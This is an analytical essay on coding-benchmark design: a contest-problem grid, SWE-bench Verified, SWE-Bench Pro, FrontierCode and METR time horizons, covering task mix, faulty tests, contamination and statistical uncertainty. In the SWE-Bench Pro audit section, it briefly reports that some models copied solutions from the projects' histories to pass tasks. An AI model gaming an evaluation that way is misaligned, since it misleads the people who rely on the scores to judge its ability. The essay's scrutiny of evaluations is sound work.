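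Claims about single cells are weaker still, because each has only 15 problems. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small samples, contains every true pass rate that would put the observed result within 1.96 standard errors. For an observed pass rate p on n problems, its limits are

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), where z = 1.96

| Solved out of 15 | Pass rate | 95% Wilson interval |
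|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 7% to 45% |
| 7 | 47% | 25% to 70% |
| 8 | 53% | 30% to 75% |
| 15 | 100% | 80% to 100% |

A Bayesian interval that starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely gives almost the same range for 0 out of 15, from 0.2% to 20.6%.

GPT-4o's zeros on hard dynamic programming and hard binary search could easily be due to chance. It solved 9.5% of all hard problems. If that were its true rate for every type, each of the seven hard cells would have a 22% chance of being zero, so we would expect one or two zeros, which is consistent with the two observed.

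Claude's results on graphs look unusual too, because it solved almost as many hard problems (7) as medium ones (8). Jha and Jha attribute this to Claude recognising standard graph structures. But if Claude had a 28.6% chance of solving each hard problem, whatever its type, there would still be a 54% chance of it solving at least 7 of the 15 hard problems in one or more of the seven types.

Of the differences that Jha and Jha explain, the smallest is on hard mathematics problems. GPT-4o solved 4 of these with the direct prompt and 2 with chain of thought, while Claude solved 2 and 3, respectively. Jha and Jha suggest that GPT-4o did better when it could use brute force instead of a formal derivation, but they concede in their limitations that a gap of two problems is only suggestive.

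The totals can support firmer conclusions. GPT-4o scored 9.2 points lower with chain of thought than with the direct prompt. The standard error of that difference is at most about 3.9 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Jha and Jha think GPT-4o writes a flawed proof and then follows it in the code, especially on greedy problems. But they don't report its greedy score with the direct prompt, so readers can't tell whether its score fell most on those problems.

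### Problems with several tags

Equal cells are meaningful only if the labels that define them are, and most Codeforces problems have more than one tag. Problems in *COFO* (2025), a dataset of Codeforces programs, have zero to eight tags, most often two. In *Problem-Solving Guide*, Kim, Cho and Na (2023) collected 7,976 problems, mainly from Codeforces. The 20 most common tags appear 19,415 times in that collection, an average of 2.4 per problem.

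The order of the list matters because Jha and Jha assign each problem to the first type it matches. The list starts with dynamic programming, then graphs, greedy choice, binary search, mathematics, data structures and implementation. A comparison with the tag counts of Kim and colleagues, whose collection is slightly larger, shows the effect of this order. The table leaves out graphs because that type combines four common tags.

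| Algorithm type | Problems with the main tag (of 7,976) | Problems assigned to the type (of 7,170) |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | 1,732 | 1,658 |
| Greedy choice | 2,302 | 1,338 |
| Binary search | 862 | 464 |
| Mathematics | 2,363 | 1,180 |
| Data structures | 1,429 | 481 |
| Implementation | 2,394 | 958 |

Dynamic programming keeps nearly all its problems because it comes first. The data structures type has about a third as many problems as its main tag, even though it also includes sorting. The remaining problems need a data structure but have no tag from the five types above it.

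A problem that combines greedy choice, sorting and dynamic programming, for example, counts as dynamic programming. The same problem would count as data structures if the list ran in the opposite order. The grid's dynamic programming problems therefore often involve other techniques, while its data structures problems do so much less often. The number of techniques a problem requires could explain part of any difference between the two types. Repeating the analysis with other orders, or counting a problem under every type it matches, would show how much the results depend on the rule.

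### A wide hard band

The hard band covers ratings from 1901 to 3500, but it effectively starts at 2000 because Codeforces ratings rise in steps of 100. In Kim and colleagues' collection, half of the problems in that range are rated 2000 to 2400, and 18% are rated 3000 or higher. The band therefore includes problems that many strong amateurs can solve and some that nearly no one can.

Two hard cells can differ a lot in difficulty even though both have 15 problems. Under the rating formula, a solver rated 2000 has a 36% chance of solving a problem rated 2100 and a 3% chance of solving one rated 2600. If most of the hard greedy problems were rated near 2100 and most of the hard dynamic programming problems near 2600, the solver would look far better at greedy choice even if it were equally good at both.

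Jha and Jha don't report the average rating in each cell, so the size of this effect is unknown. They could have reduced it by splitting the hard band or by choosing problems so that the ratings in each cell matched.

### What counted as solved

Passing a problem is easier in this study than on Codeforces, which runs many hidden tests. Jha and Jha ran at most three public tests per problem. In CodeContests, the public tests are the examples in the problem statement, which average about two per problem, so the models had usually seen the expected outputs in the prompt.

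Wrong programs are more likely to pass when a problem has few tests. Li and colleagues checked one passing program by hand for each of 50 problems and found that 62% were wrong when the problems had about 12 tests each. With about 204 tests each and the poorly tested problems removed, 4% were wrong. Those rates don't carry over directly to GPT-4o and Claude, because Li and colleagues' system, AlphaCode, generated up to a million programs per problem, which gave wrong ones many more chances to pass. But having too few tests still inflates scores when a model makes fewer attempts. On *OJBench*, a set of 232 contest problems, every model's pass rate also fell as the number of tests increased.

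Weak tests can also let a model pass without using the type of algorithm a problem is meant to test. *AlgoBench* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) describes a problem about choosing the most valuable items that fit in a bag. The problem needs dynamic programming, but models passed its tests with a greedy rule that gives wrong answers in some cases. Small tests also let slow programs pass. Only one of the 314 failures in the grid was due to the time limit, so a model could sometimes solve a "dynamic programming" problem by trying every combination.

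The output check can also fail correct programs, because it required exactly the expected output and many contest problems accept several answers. For example, there are often many ways to order a list of tasks so that each comes after the ones it depends on. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CodeContests+* that the original dataset has no special checkers for such problems, so a program that prints a different valid order fails. This matters for the conclusion that most failures come from faulty logic, because such a program is recorded as a "wrong answer". Wrong answers make up 183 of GPT-4o's 199 failures and 80 of Claude's 115, but it is unknown how many of those programs were correct.

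A model that had found the right method could also fail because of the limit on output length. The plan, the proof and the code together had to fit in 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Claude often used more than 1,000 before it started on the code. Its compile errors (code that Python could not read) rose from 9 with the direct prompt to 31 with chain of thought. Jha and Jha mainly blame a failure to follow formatting instructions, but they also report that the limit cut some answers short. If all 31 programs had been correct, Claude would have scored 73.3% instead of 63.5%. For comparison, *OJBench* allowed reasoning models about 64,000 tokens.

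The choice of Python may also affect the scores. In *OJBench*, o4-mini scored 33% in Python and 46% in C++, the usual language of programming contests, while GPT-4o scored about 10% in both. A comparison of models in one language may therefore not hold in another.

### Old problems and the difficulty curve

Every problem in the grid was public by July 2021, more than two years before GPT-4o's training data ended. Solutions were also easy to find, since CodeContests itself includes roughly 330 correct human programs per training problem. Jha and Jha therefore say they measure a combination of recall and reasoning.

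Contamination may affect the bands unequally. *ELABORATION* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on Codeforces and AtCoder problems from before and after November 2023, when its training data ends.

| GPT-4o's pass rate | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems from before the cutoff | 80.4% | 50.5% | 20.8% |
| Problems from after the cutoff | 74.1% | 31.7% | 10.3% |

The pass rate fell by less than a tenth on easy problems but by half on hard ones. The newer problems may also have been harder within each band, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. If it explains much of it, the true decline from easy to hard is steeper than the one measured on the grid.

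Changing old problems is another way to test for recall. Song and colleagues altered contest problems so that the original solution no longer worked. The average pass rate of five models, including GPT-4o, fell from 85.1% to 53.6%. The drop is consistent with recall, but the changes often added requirements or raised the limits on input size, so many of the new problems may have been harder.

Jha and Jha argue that failures on such old problems are especially informative because the models had probably seen the solutions. This is a reasonable way to interpret a low score, provided the output limit and the exact-match rule didn't cause it. The argument doesn't help compare problem types, because solutions to some types may be more common in the training data than others.

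### What equal cells achieve

The grid's main benefit is that it separates algorithm type from difficulty. Among the 7,170 problems, 66% of those assigned to dynamic programming are hard, compared with 12% of those assigned to implementation. The table shows how each model would score on the two types if each type kept its original mix of difficulty bands.

| | Dynamic programming | Implementation |
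|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original mix | 17% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, equal bands | 36% | 42% |
| Claude, original mix | 39% | 82% |
| Claude, equal bands | 60% | 64% |

With the original mix, Claude appears to be twice as good at implementation as at dynamic programming. Most of that 43-point gap comes from the difference in difficulty between the two sets of problems. If Claude had the same pass rate on both types within each difficulty band, it would still score about 44% on dynamic programming and 79% on implementation. Using the same number of problems in each band removes the effect of difficulty and leaves a difference of two problems out of 45.

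Balance also prevents empty cells. A random sample of 315 problems from the full collection would contain about 48 hard dynamic programming problems but only three easy binary search problems. The grid has 15 of each, which is enough to show that Claude does well on easy binary search but not enough to tell whether it does better there than on easy graph problems.

With 105 problems in each band, the grid shows clearly how pass rates fall with difficulty, and readers can reweight the bands to match their own target population. Results for the 21 individual cells are mostly useful for deciding what to test next. The cells could have been larger, since even the smallest had 72 problems available. Using 72 in every cell would have taken 1,512 problems and narrowed the interval around a 20% pass rate from 7–45% to about 12–31%.

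## SWE-bench Verified and its successors: short fixes from few repositories

Contest problems start from an empty file, but professional programmers mostly change existing code. *SWE-bench* (2023) tests something closer to that work, using 2,294 real tasks from 12 public Python projects. In August 2024, OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators selected 500 of these tasks after a quality check to form SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding agents. Most of its tasks are short bug fixes, and almost half come from a single project.

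### From puzzles to repairs

Each task starts from a problem report (an "issue") in a project's code repository. A developer fixed the problem, and the project's maintainers accepted the fix together with new tests. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It must find the right place to make changes, in codebases that average 438,000 lines, and write a patch (a set of changes to the code).

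A script then runs two groups of tests that the agent hasn't seen. Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check that the problem is gone. The second group passed both before and after, so they check that the patch breaks nothing else. The patch must pass all the tests in both groups.

The kind of change and the repository are more useful categories for these tasks than algorithm labels such as "dynamic programming", which describe little of the work. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) report that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% feature requests and 4% refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. The repository matters because each project has its own structure, conventions and subject. Django, for example, is a framework for building websites, while SymPy does algebra.

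### What the 500 tasks are

According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the difficulty labels are developers' estimates of how long an experienced engineer would need to work out and write each fix. The table combines the counts in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) with the average patch sizes from Brand and Denain.

| Estimated time to fix | Tasks | Share | Average lines changed |
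|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 38.8% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 52.2% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 8.4% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 0.6% | – |

The commonly cited figures are therefore right: 91% of the tasks have estimates under an hour, and three have estimates over four hours. (OpenAI counts 196 tasks in the shortest band instead of 194, which leaves the 91% unchanged.)

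Django accounts for 231 of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 46%. The five largest repositories supply over 80% of the tasks, and the five smallest supply about 8%, an average of roughly eight tasks each. Splitting the tasks by both repository and difficulty leaves many groups nearly empty, because the 42 tasks in the 1-to-4-hour band average fewer than four per repository.

Estimates of the average patch size vary, probably because people count changed lines differently. Raykar (2025) gives a mean of 11 lines and a median of 4. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) counts 161 tasks that need changes to only one or two lines.

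The time estimates may be too low. Brand and Denain describe a small test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes to fix four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks. Four tasks are too few to correct the labels, and the engineers may not have known the code well.

### How the quality check changed the mix

SWE-bench Verified is easier than its parent set, although OpenAI didn't deliberately choose easy tasks. It had 93 developers review 1,699 random SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewers per task. OpenAI removed any task if at least one reviewer found a serious fault in its description or tests, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks and left about 539. It then kept as many as it could of the tasks that would take over an hour to complete, and filled the rest of the set at random.

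Few long tasks passed the review. About 22% of the 1,699 tasks, or 377, were estimated to take over an hour, and SWE-bench Verified includes only 45 of those. If OpenAI kept every long task that passed, the review rejected 88% of long tasks and about 63% of short ones. A large change is harder to describe fully and harder to test without assuming a particular solution, so removing unfair tasks also removed difficult ones. The selection also raised Django's share of the tasks from 37% in the original benchmark, according to Epoch AI, to 46%.

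GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The smaller share of long tasks explains little of this increase. Even if GPT-4o had solved none of the long tasks, raising the share of under-an-hour tasks from 78% to 91% would have lifted its score only to about 19%. A shift towards easier tasks within the under-an-hour group could have raised it further. But OpenAI also found higher pass rates within the difficulty bands, as one would expect if the review removed many impossible tasks.

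### Three tasks, 0.6 points

Solving all three of the longest tasks adds 0.6 points to an agent's score. The choice of scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, can change the score by ten times as much. Vals AI measured 82.6% for GPT-5.5 with a minimal scaffold and 76.4% with OpenAI's Codex.

The table shows six of the 88 entries on the Vals AI leaderboard.

| Model | Under 15 min | 15 min–1 h | 1–4 h | Over 4 h | All |
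|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 97% | 90% | 3 of 3 | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 97% | 95% | 100% | 3 of 3 | 96.4% |
| Inkling Small | 94% | 80% | 43% | 1 of 3 | 82.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84% | 77% | 76% | 2 of 3 | 79.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (highest effort) | 88% | 76% | 50% | 0 of 3 | 78.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 56% | 36% | 5% | 1 of 3 | 41.4% |

Mistral Large 3 solved one of the three longest tasks and GPT-5.4 solved none, although GPT-5.4 is far stronger overall. The 95% Wilson interval for solving one of three tasks is 6% to 79%. A score on SWE-bench Verified therefore contains almost no information about work that takes a person more than half a day.

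The 1-to-4-hour band has enough tasks to show large differences between models, but too few to change the total score much. Inkling Small beats Claude Sonnet 5 by 2.6 points overall, though Sonnet solved 32 of the band's 42 tasks and Inkling only 18. If 22% of the tasks took over an hour, as in the original SWE-bench, Sonnet would lead with about 79% to Inkling's 76%. This pair is an extreme case picked from 88 entries, so chance probably exaggerates the gap. Even so, it shows that the quality check could have changed which of two models ranks higher.

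### Why faulty tests collect among the failures

Annotators estimated that each of the 18 tasks DeepSeek V4 Pro failed would take under an hour, so difficulty as they judged it doesn't explain the failures. Faulty tests are a more likely cause, because they make up a growing share of a model's failures as the model improves.

Suppose a share d of the tasks is faulty, a model fails a fraction g of those, and it fails a fraction f of the sound tasks. Then

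faulty share of all failures = dg / ( dg + (1 − d)f )

If 10% of tasks are faulty and a model fails 90% of those, its score depends on how well it does on the other tasks.

| Sound tasks the model fails | Faulty share of all its failures |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 5% | 67% |

The benchmark is the same in all three rows. If a designer defines the hardest band as the tasks that strong models fail, faulty tasks will make up a growing share of that band as models improve. Models may then seem to have reached a limit when only faulty tests are keeping their scores from rising.

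Brand and Denain looked for faults in this part of the benchmark in June 2025. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty.

### OpenAI's February 2026 audit

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found more faults. The company ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, which is 82 tasks:

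- **Tests that are too narrow (35.5%)** require details that the issue never mentions. In one task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.
- **Tests that are too wide (18.8%)** check for additional behaviour. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- **Other faults** account for the remaining 5.1%.

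The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit left out 362 of the tasks.

OpenAI also tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task for up to 15 turns, to draw out details they could only have memorised. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. In another case, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the issue didn't clearly specify, and linked it to a later version of Django. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but the audit doesn't estimate how many points they gained from it.

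The best score at the time was 80.9%, and progress had slowed. If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible to solve fairly, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, so models seemed close to the maximum. By September, however, Claude Opus 5 had solved 485 tasks, which must include at least 67 of the 82. Perhaps newer models remember more of the original fixes, or are better at guessing what a project's maintainers would have done. The reviewers may also have judged some tasks impossible when they were only unclear. It isn't possible to tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

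OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Vals AI no longer tests new models on it either.

### SWE-Bench Pro: larger changes, more repositories

Deng and colleagues at Scale AI designed SWE-Bench Pro to correct the mix. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, including 18 private ones bought from startups. They capped each repository at 100 tasks, which is less than 14% of the 731 public tasks. They also left out trivial edits, and the average reference solution changes 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. The tasks include new features as well as bug fixes, and the languages are Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript.

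Pass rates in 2025 fell as the number of files a fix had to change grew, and they were generally higher for Go and Python than for JavaScript and TypeScript. They also varied by repository, with some repositories below 10% for every model and others above 50% for some models. These comparisons can't separate the effects of language, size of change and repository, because the first two vary with the third.

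Larger changes can be written correctly in more ways, so tests are more likely to reject a correct solution. Human writers therefore added a list of requirements to each task's prompt and, where necessary, the names used in the tests. Without these additions, GPT-5's pass rate on the same tasks fell from 25.9% to 8.4%.

Spending limits also affect scores. Those GPT-5 runs could cost at most $2 each. In the main results, which didn't have this limit, GPT-5 scored 41.8%. It led Claude Sonnet 4 by 8 points with the limit and trailed it by 1 point without it. OpenAI later wrote that the best scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but 23.3% was GPT-5's score at medium effort under the $2 limit, so some of the rise probably came from lifting the limit.

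### The July 2026 audit and a repaired version

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro it had made five months earlier. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public set). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

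The audit found tests that are too strict, prompts that omit requirements or mislead, and tests that check too little. Because of the lax tests, some "broken" tasks raise scores instead of lowering them.

Claude Fable 5 had passed 587 tasks, or 80.3%. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Tests that check too little were the main fault in only about 69 tasks, so they can't explain all 105 passes, but copying may explain some. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

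*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repairs the tasks by correcting the instructions and leaving the tests unchanged. The strongest systems fail fewer than 1% of the repaired tasks, which suggests that most of the remaining failures on the original set were caused by faults in the tasks rather than the size of the changes. The repairs could also have made the tasks easier, since clearer instructions give more help. The team used strong agents' failures to find 39 faulty tasks that an earlier check had missed, and looking for faults mainly among failed tasks will tend to raise the pass rate.

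Other successors draw their tasks from even more repositories. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks from 91 repositories in five languages. No single project can dominate such a set, but it has too few tasks per repository, barely more than one on average, to show where a model is weak.

### FrontierCode: new tasks and a stricter standard

FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, changes the grading as well as the tasks. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents 150 tasks from 36 repositories, written by the projects' own maintainers. A patch scores zero unless it meets every condition a maintainer would require before accepting it. If it does, its score also depends on qualities such as readability.

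One task requires a helper function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The program's output was correct, but the patch failed because a later change to the helper would affect only the first line.

OpenAI's auditors might have called such a condition too narrow, since it enforces a detail the prompt doesn't specify. Cognition considers inferring such details part of the job. The condition is fair if a competent newcomer to the project could work it out from the code and the request.

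The first version also shows how difficulty affects scores when the grading stays the same. Lu and colleagues report scores for all 150 tasks, the hardest 100 and the hardest 50. Subtracting the results for each smaller set from those for the next larger one gives approximate scores for each third of the tasks.

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest 50 | 87% | 79% |
| Middle 50 | 55% | 28% |
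| Hardest 50 | 13% | 4% |
| All 150 | 52% | 37% |

Opus scores from 13% to 87% depending on the mix of problems. Kimi looks close to Opus on the easiest tasks but scores half as much on the middle third.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more repositories than version 1.1 and adds categories such as security patches and performance improvements. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines and 67% more files, and its tasks have 43% more conditions that a patch must meet. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at release, 45.5%.

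### Did the rankings change?

The successors lowered scores much more than they changed the order of models. The table compares four models on all three benchmarks. The SWE-bench Verified results come from Vals AI, the SWE-Bench Pro scores from The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, and the scores on FrontierCode's hardest 50 tasks from The Decoder and from Lu and colleagues.

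| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | FrontierCode, hardest 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 58.6% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 54.2% | 4.7% |

The order is the same in every column. Four older models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B) also keep their order between the Vals AI leaderboard and the main results of Deng and colleagues. But most of these models are several points apart, and a change of mix is more likely to reorder close competitors. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) found that neighbouring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the tests' errors, so the order of close competitors there means little anyway.

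SWE-Bench Pro's public and private tasks use the same kind of grading but come from different repositories. GPT-5 beat Claude Opus 4.1 by 25.9% to 22.7% on the public tasks under the $2 limit, while Opus led by 17.8% to 15.7% on the 276 private ones. The private lead is about six tasks, which chance could easily produce, and the cost limit may have differed, so the reversal is weak evidence that the choice of repositories matters.

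FrontierCode 2.0 changed the ranking more clearly. The table lists the eight models Cognition compared, ordered by their scores on version 1.1.

| Model | Version 1.1 (rank) | Version 2.0 (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% (1st) | 45.5% (1st) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% (2nd) | 42.8% (2nd) |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% (3rd) | 23.9% (6th) |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% (4th) | 28.6% (3rd) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% (5th) | 26.3% (4th) |
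| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% (6th) | 24.3% (5th) |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% (7th) | 17.7% (8th) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% (8th) | 19.3% (7th) |

Four of the 28 possible pairs of models change order, and three of those involve SWE-2, which drops from third place to sixth. The gap between the best and worst models grows from 11 points to 28. But Cognition changed the repositories, the categories, the size of the tasks and the strictness of the grading all at once, so these results can't show which change hurt SWE-2.

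Stricter grading can lower scores even when the tasks stay the same. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests and would have rejected many of them. The patches came from three repositories that supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A lower score on FrontierCode therefore does not prove that its tasks are harder to solve.

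Cognition could separate the two effects by grading every patch for both versions' tasks twice, once on whether the code works and once on all the conditions. If SWE-2 still fell behind when only working code counted, the new tasks would be the cause, and if it fell behind only under the full conditions, the stricter standard would be.

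## METR time horizons: a trend resting on few long tasks

SWE-bench Verified has only three tasks that would take an engineer more than four hours, too few to show how well models handle long tasks. METR built a benchmark to measure this. It times people on software tasks that last from one second to more than 20 hours, has models attempt the same tasks, and reports the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's chart of horizons against release dates became one of the best-known charts of AI progress. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

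A time horizon seems to depend less on the mix of problems than a percentage score does, because its calculation accounts for each task's difficulty. But it still depends on how many tasks METR has near that length and what those tasks are about.

### From human times to a horizon

METR's January 2026 suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. Of these, 66 are very short, 157 come from the HCAST collection, and five come from RE-Bench, where most tasks involve improving machine-learning code. Most of the suite covers software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

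METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It hires professionals with about five years of experience on average and generally gives them the same instructions as the models, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically make about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

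Each model then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and a script marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the chance of success on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Each model has its own h and β. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Apart from this slope, the formula is the same as the item response formula from the first section, with the logarithm of h as the model's ability and the logarithm of t as the task's difficulty.

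The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate q:

horizon at q = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

GPT-5, for example, has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon would be 34 minutes with a slope of 1 and 14 minutes with a slope of 0.6.

Many tasks are variations on a theme, so METR groups them into 79 families of one to 20 tasks and reduces the weight of each task in a large family. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) sets out, the best h and β are those that maximise

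Σ w [ s ln p + (1 − s) ln(1 − p) ], where w = 1/√n

Here s is the share of successful attempts at a task, and n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore has four times the weight of a family with one task, instead of 16 times. Removing these weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

METR calculates the confidence interval with a bootstrap. In each round, it draws task families at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It resamples the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task the same way, then fits the curve again. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. Because some rounds leave out whole families, the interval reflects how much the result depends on which tasks METR happened to include. It often runs from half to twice the estimate.

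The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the time a model can work on its own. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a model doesn't have an even chance on every task at its horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

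### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

In 2025 the best models had horizons of roughly one to five hours. Tasks near a model's horizon are the most informative about its ability, so METR needed many tasks in that range. *How to game the METR plot* (December 2025), by shash42, counted only 14 tasks of one to four hours in METR's data. If a model solves half of 14 tasks, its pass rate has a margin of error of 26 percentage points.

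Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but METR put its horizon at 59 minutes, which implies a success rate below 50% on tasks of that length. METR fits one smooth curve to all the results, and the model's failures on all six of the longer tasks in this sparse band pulled the curve down. Six tasks are weak evidence, since the 95% Wilson interval for 0 successes in 6 tasks is 0% to 39%.

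Many of the 14 tasks were about cybersecurity or machine learning. A company that trained its models heavily on those two subjects could have raised their horizons a lot without improving them much at other programming, even if it didn't intend to influence METR's chart. Tasks in METR's suite also differ in how well defined they are, and the kinds of task that are common at a certain length affect the estimate for every model with a horizon near that length. Horizons of one to four hours in 2025 therefore partly reflected progress on a few kinds of task.

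### Claude Opus 4.6 near the end of the scale

METR added more tasks in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. The suite has far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and METR more often had to guess how long people would need for the very long ones.

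In its March analysis, METR recalculated the horizon under several other assumptions.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Without the public tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Without the public tasks and adjusted for errors | 5 h 20 min |

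All five values fall within the 95% interval, though the last one barely does. Removing the public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% but changes most other models' horizons by only 5% to 10%.

The 34 public tasks make up about 15% of the suite and include all five from RE-Bench. METR considers the results legitimate because Opus 4.6 is also strong on other optimisation tasks, although contamination would be an obvious explanation for the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones.

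Opus 4.6's longer time horizon than the previous model, Opus 4.5, comes almost entirely from four RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.5 solved these in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Four tasks of one kind can add hours to a horizon because so few other tasks are of similar length.

### Why failing short tasks can lengthen a horizon

In the second row of the table, counting every task under 15 minutes as solved lowers the model's horizon from 12 hours to 9. The horizon falls because of the shape of the curve, even though the change can only improve the model's results.

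The table below compares the two fits. Their slopes, about 0.6 and 1, are estimates based on METR's figures for the 50% and 80% horizons. The 80% horizon nearly doubles, from just over one hour to just over two.

| Human time | Predicted success, standard fit | Predicted success, short tasks counted as solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.8% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 90% |
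| 4 hours | 66% | 69% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 27% |

Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that should be trivial for it. The steeper curve gives only a 0.2% chance of failure on a one-minute task, and the fitting method heavily penalises a curve for results that the curve makes very unlikely. One failure on a one-minute task lowers the curve's total score by 6.3, as much as nine failures on nine-hour tasks, which are at the model's horizon and lower the score by 0.7 each.

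A flatter curve reduces the penalty because it allows for more failures on short tasks. But the whole curve has one slope, so flattening it also raises the predicted success on very long tasks. If the suite had many tasks of 15 to 30 hours, the model's failures on them would keep those predictions low. It has few tasks that long and none over 30 hours, so the crossing point moves out to 12 hours. Among the models METR checked, only Opus 4.6 was close enough to the end of the scale for this to reduce its horizon substantially.

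METR tried about a dozen other curves, including some with a small failure rate on even the easiest tasks. These alternatives changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. A version with the same slope for all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, which suggests that METR has too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model.

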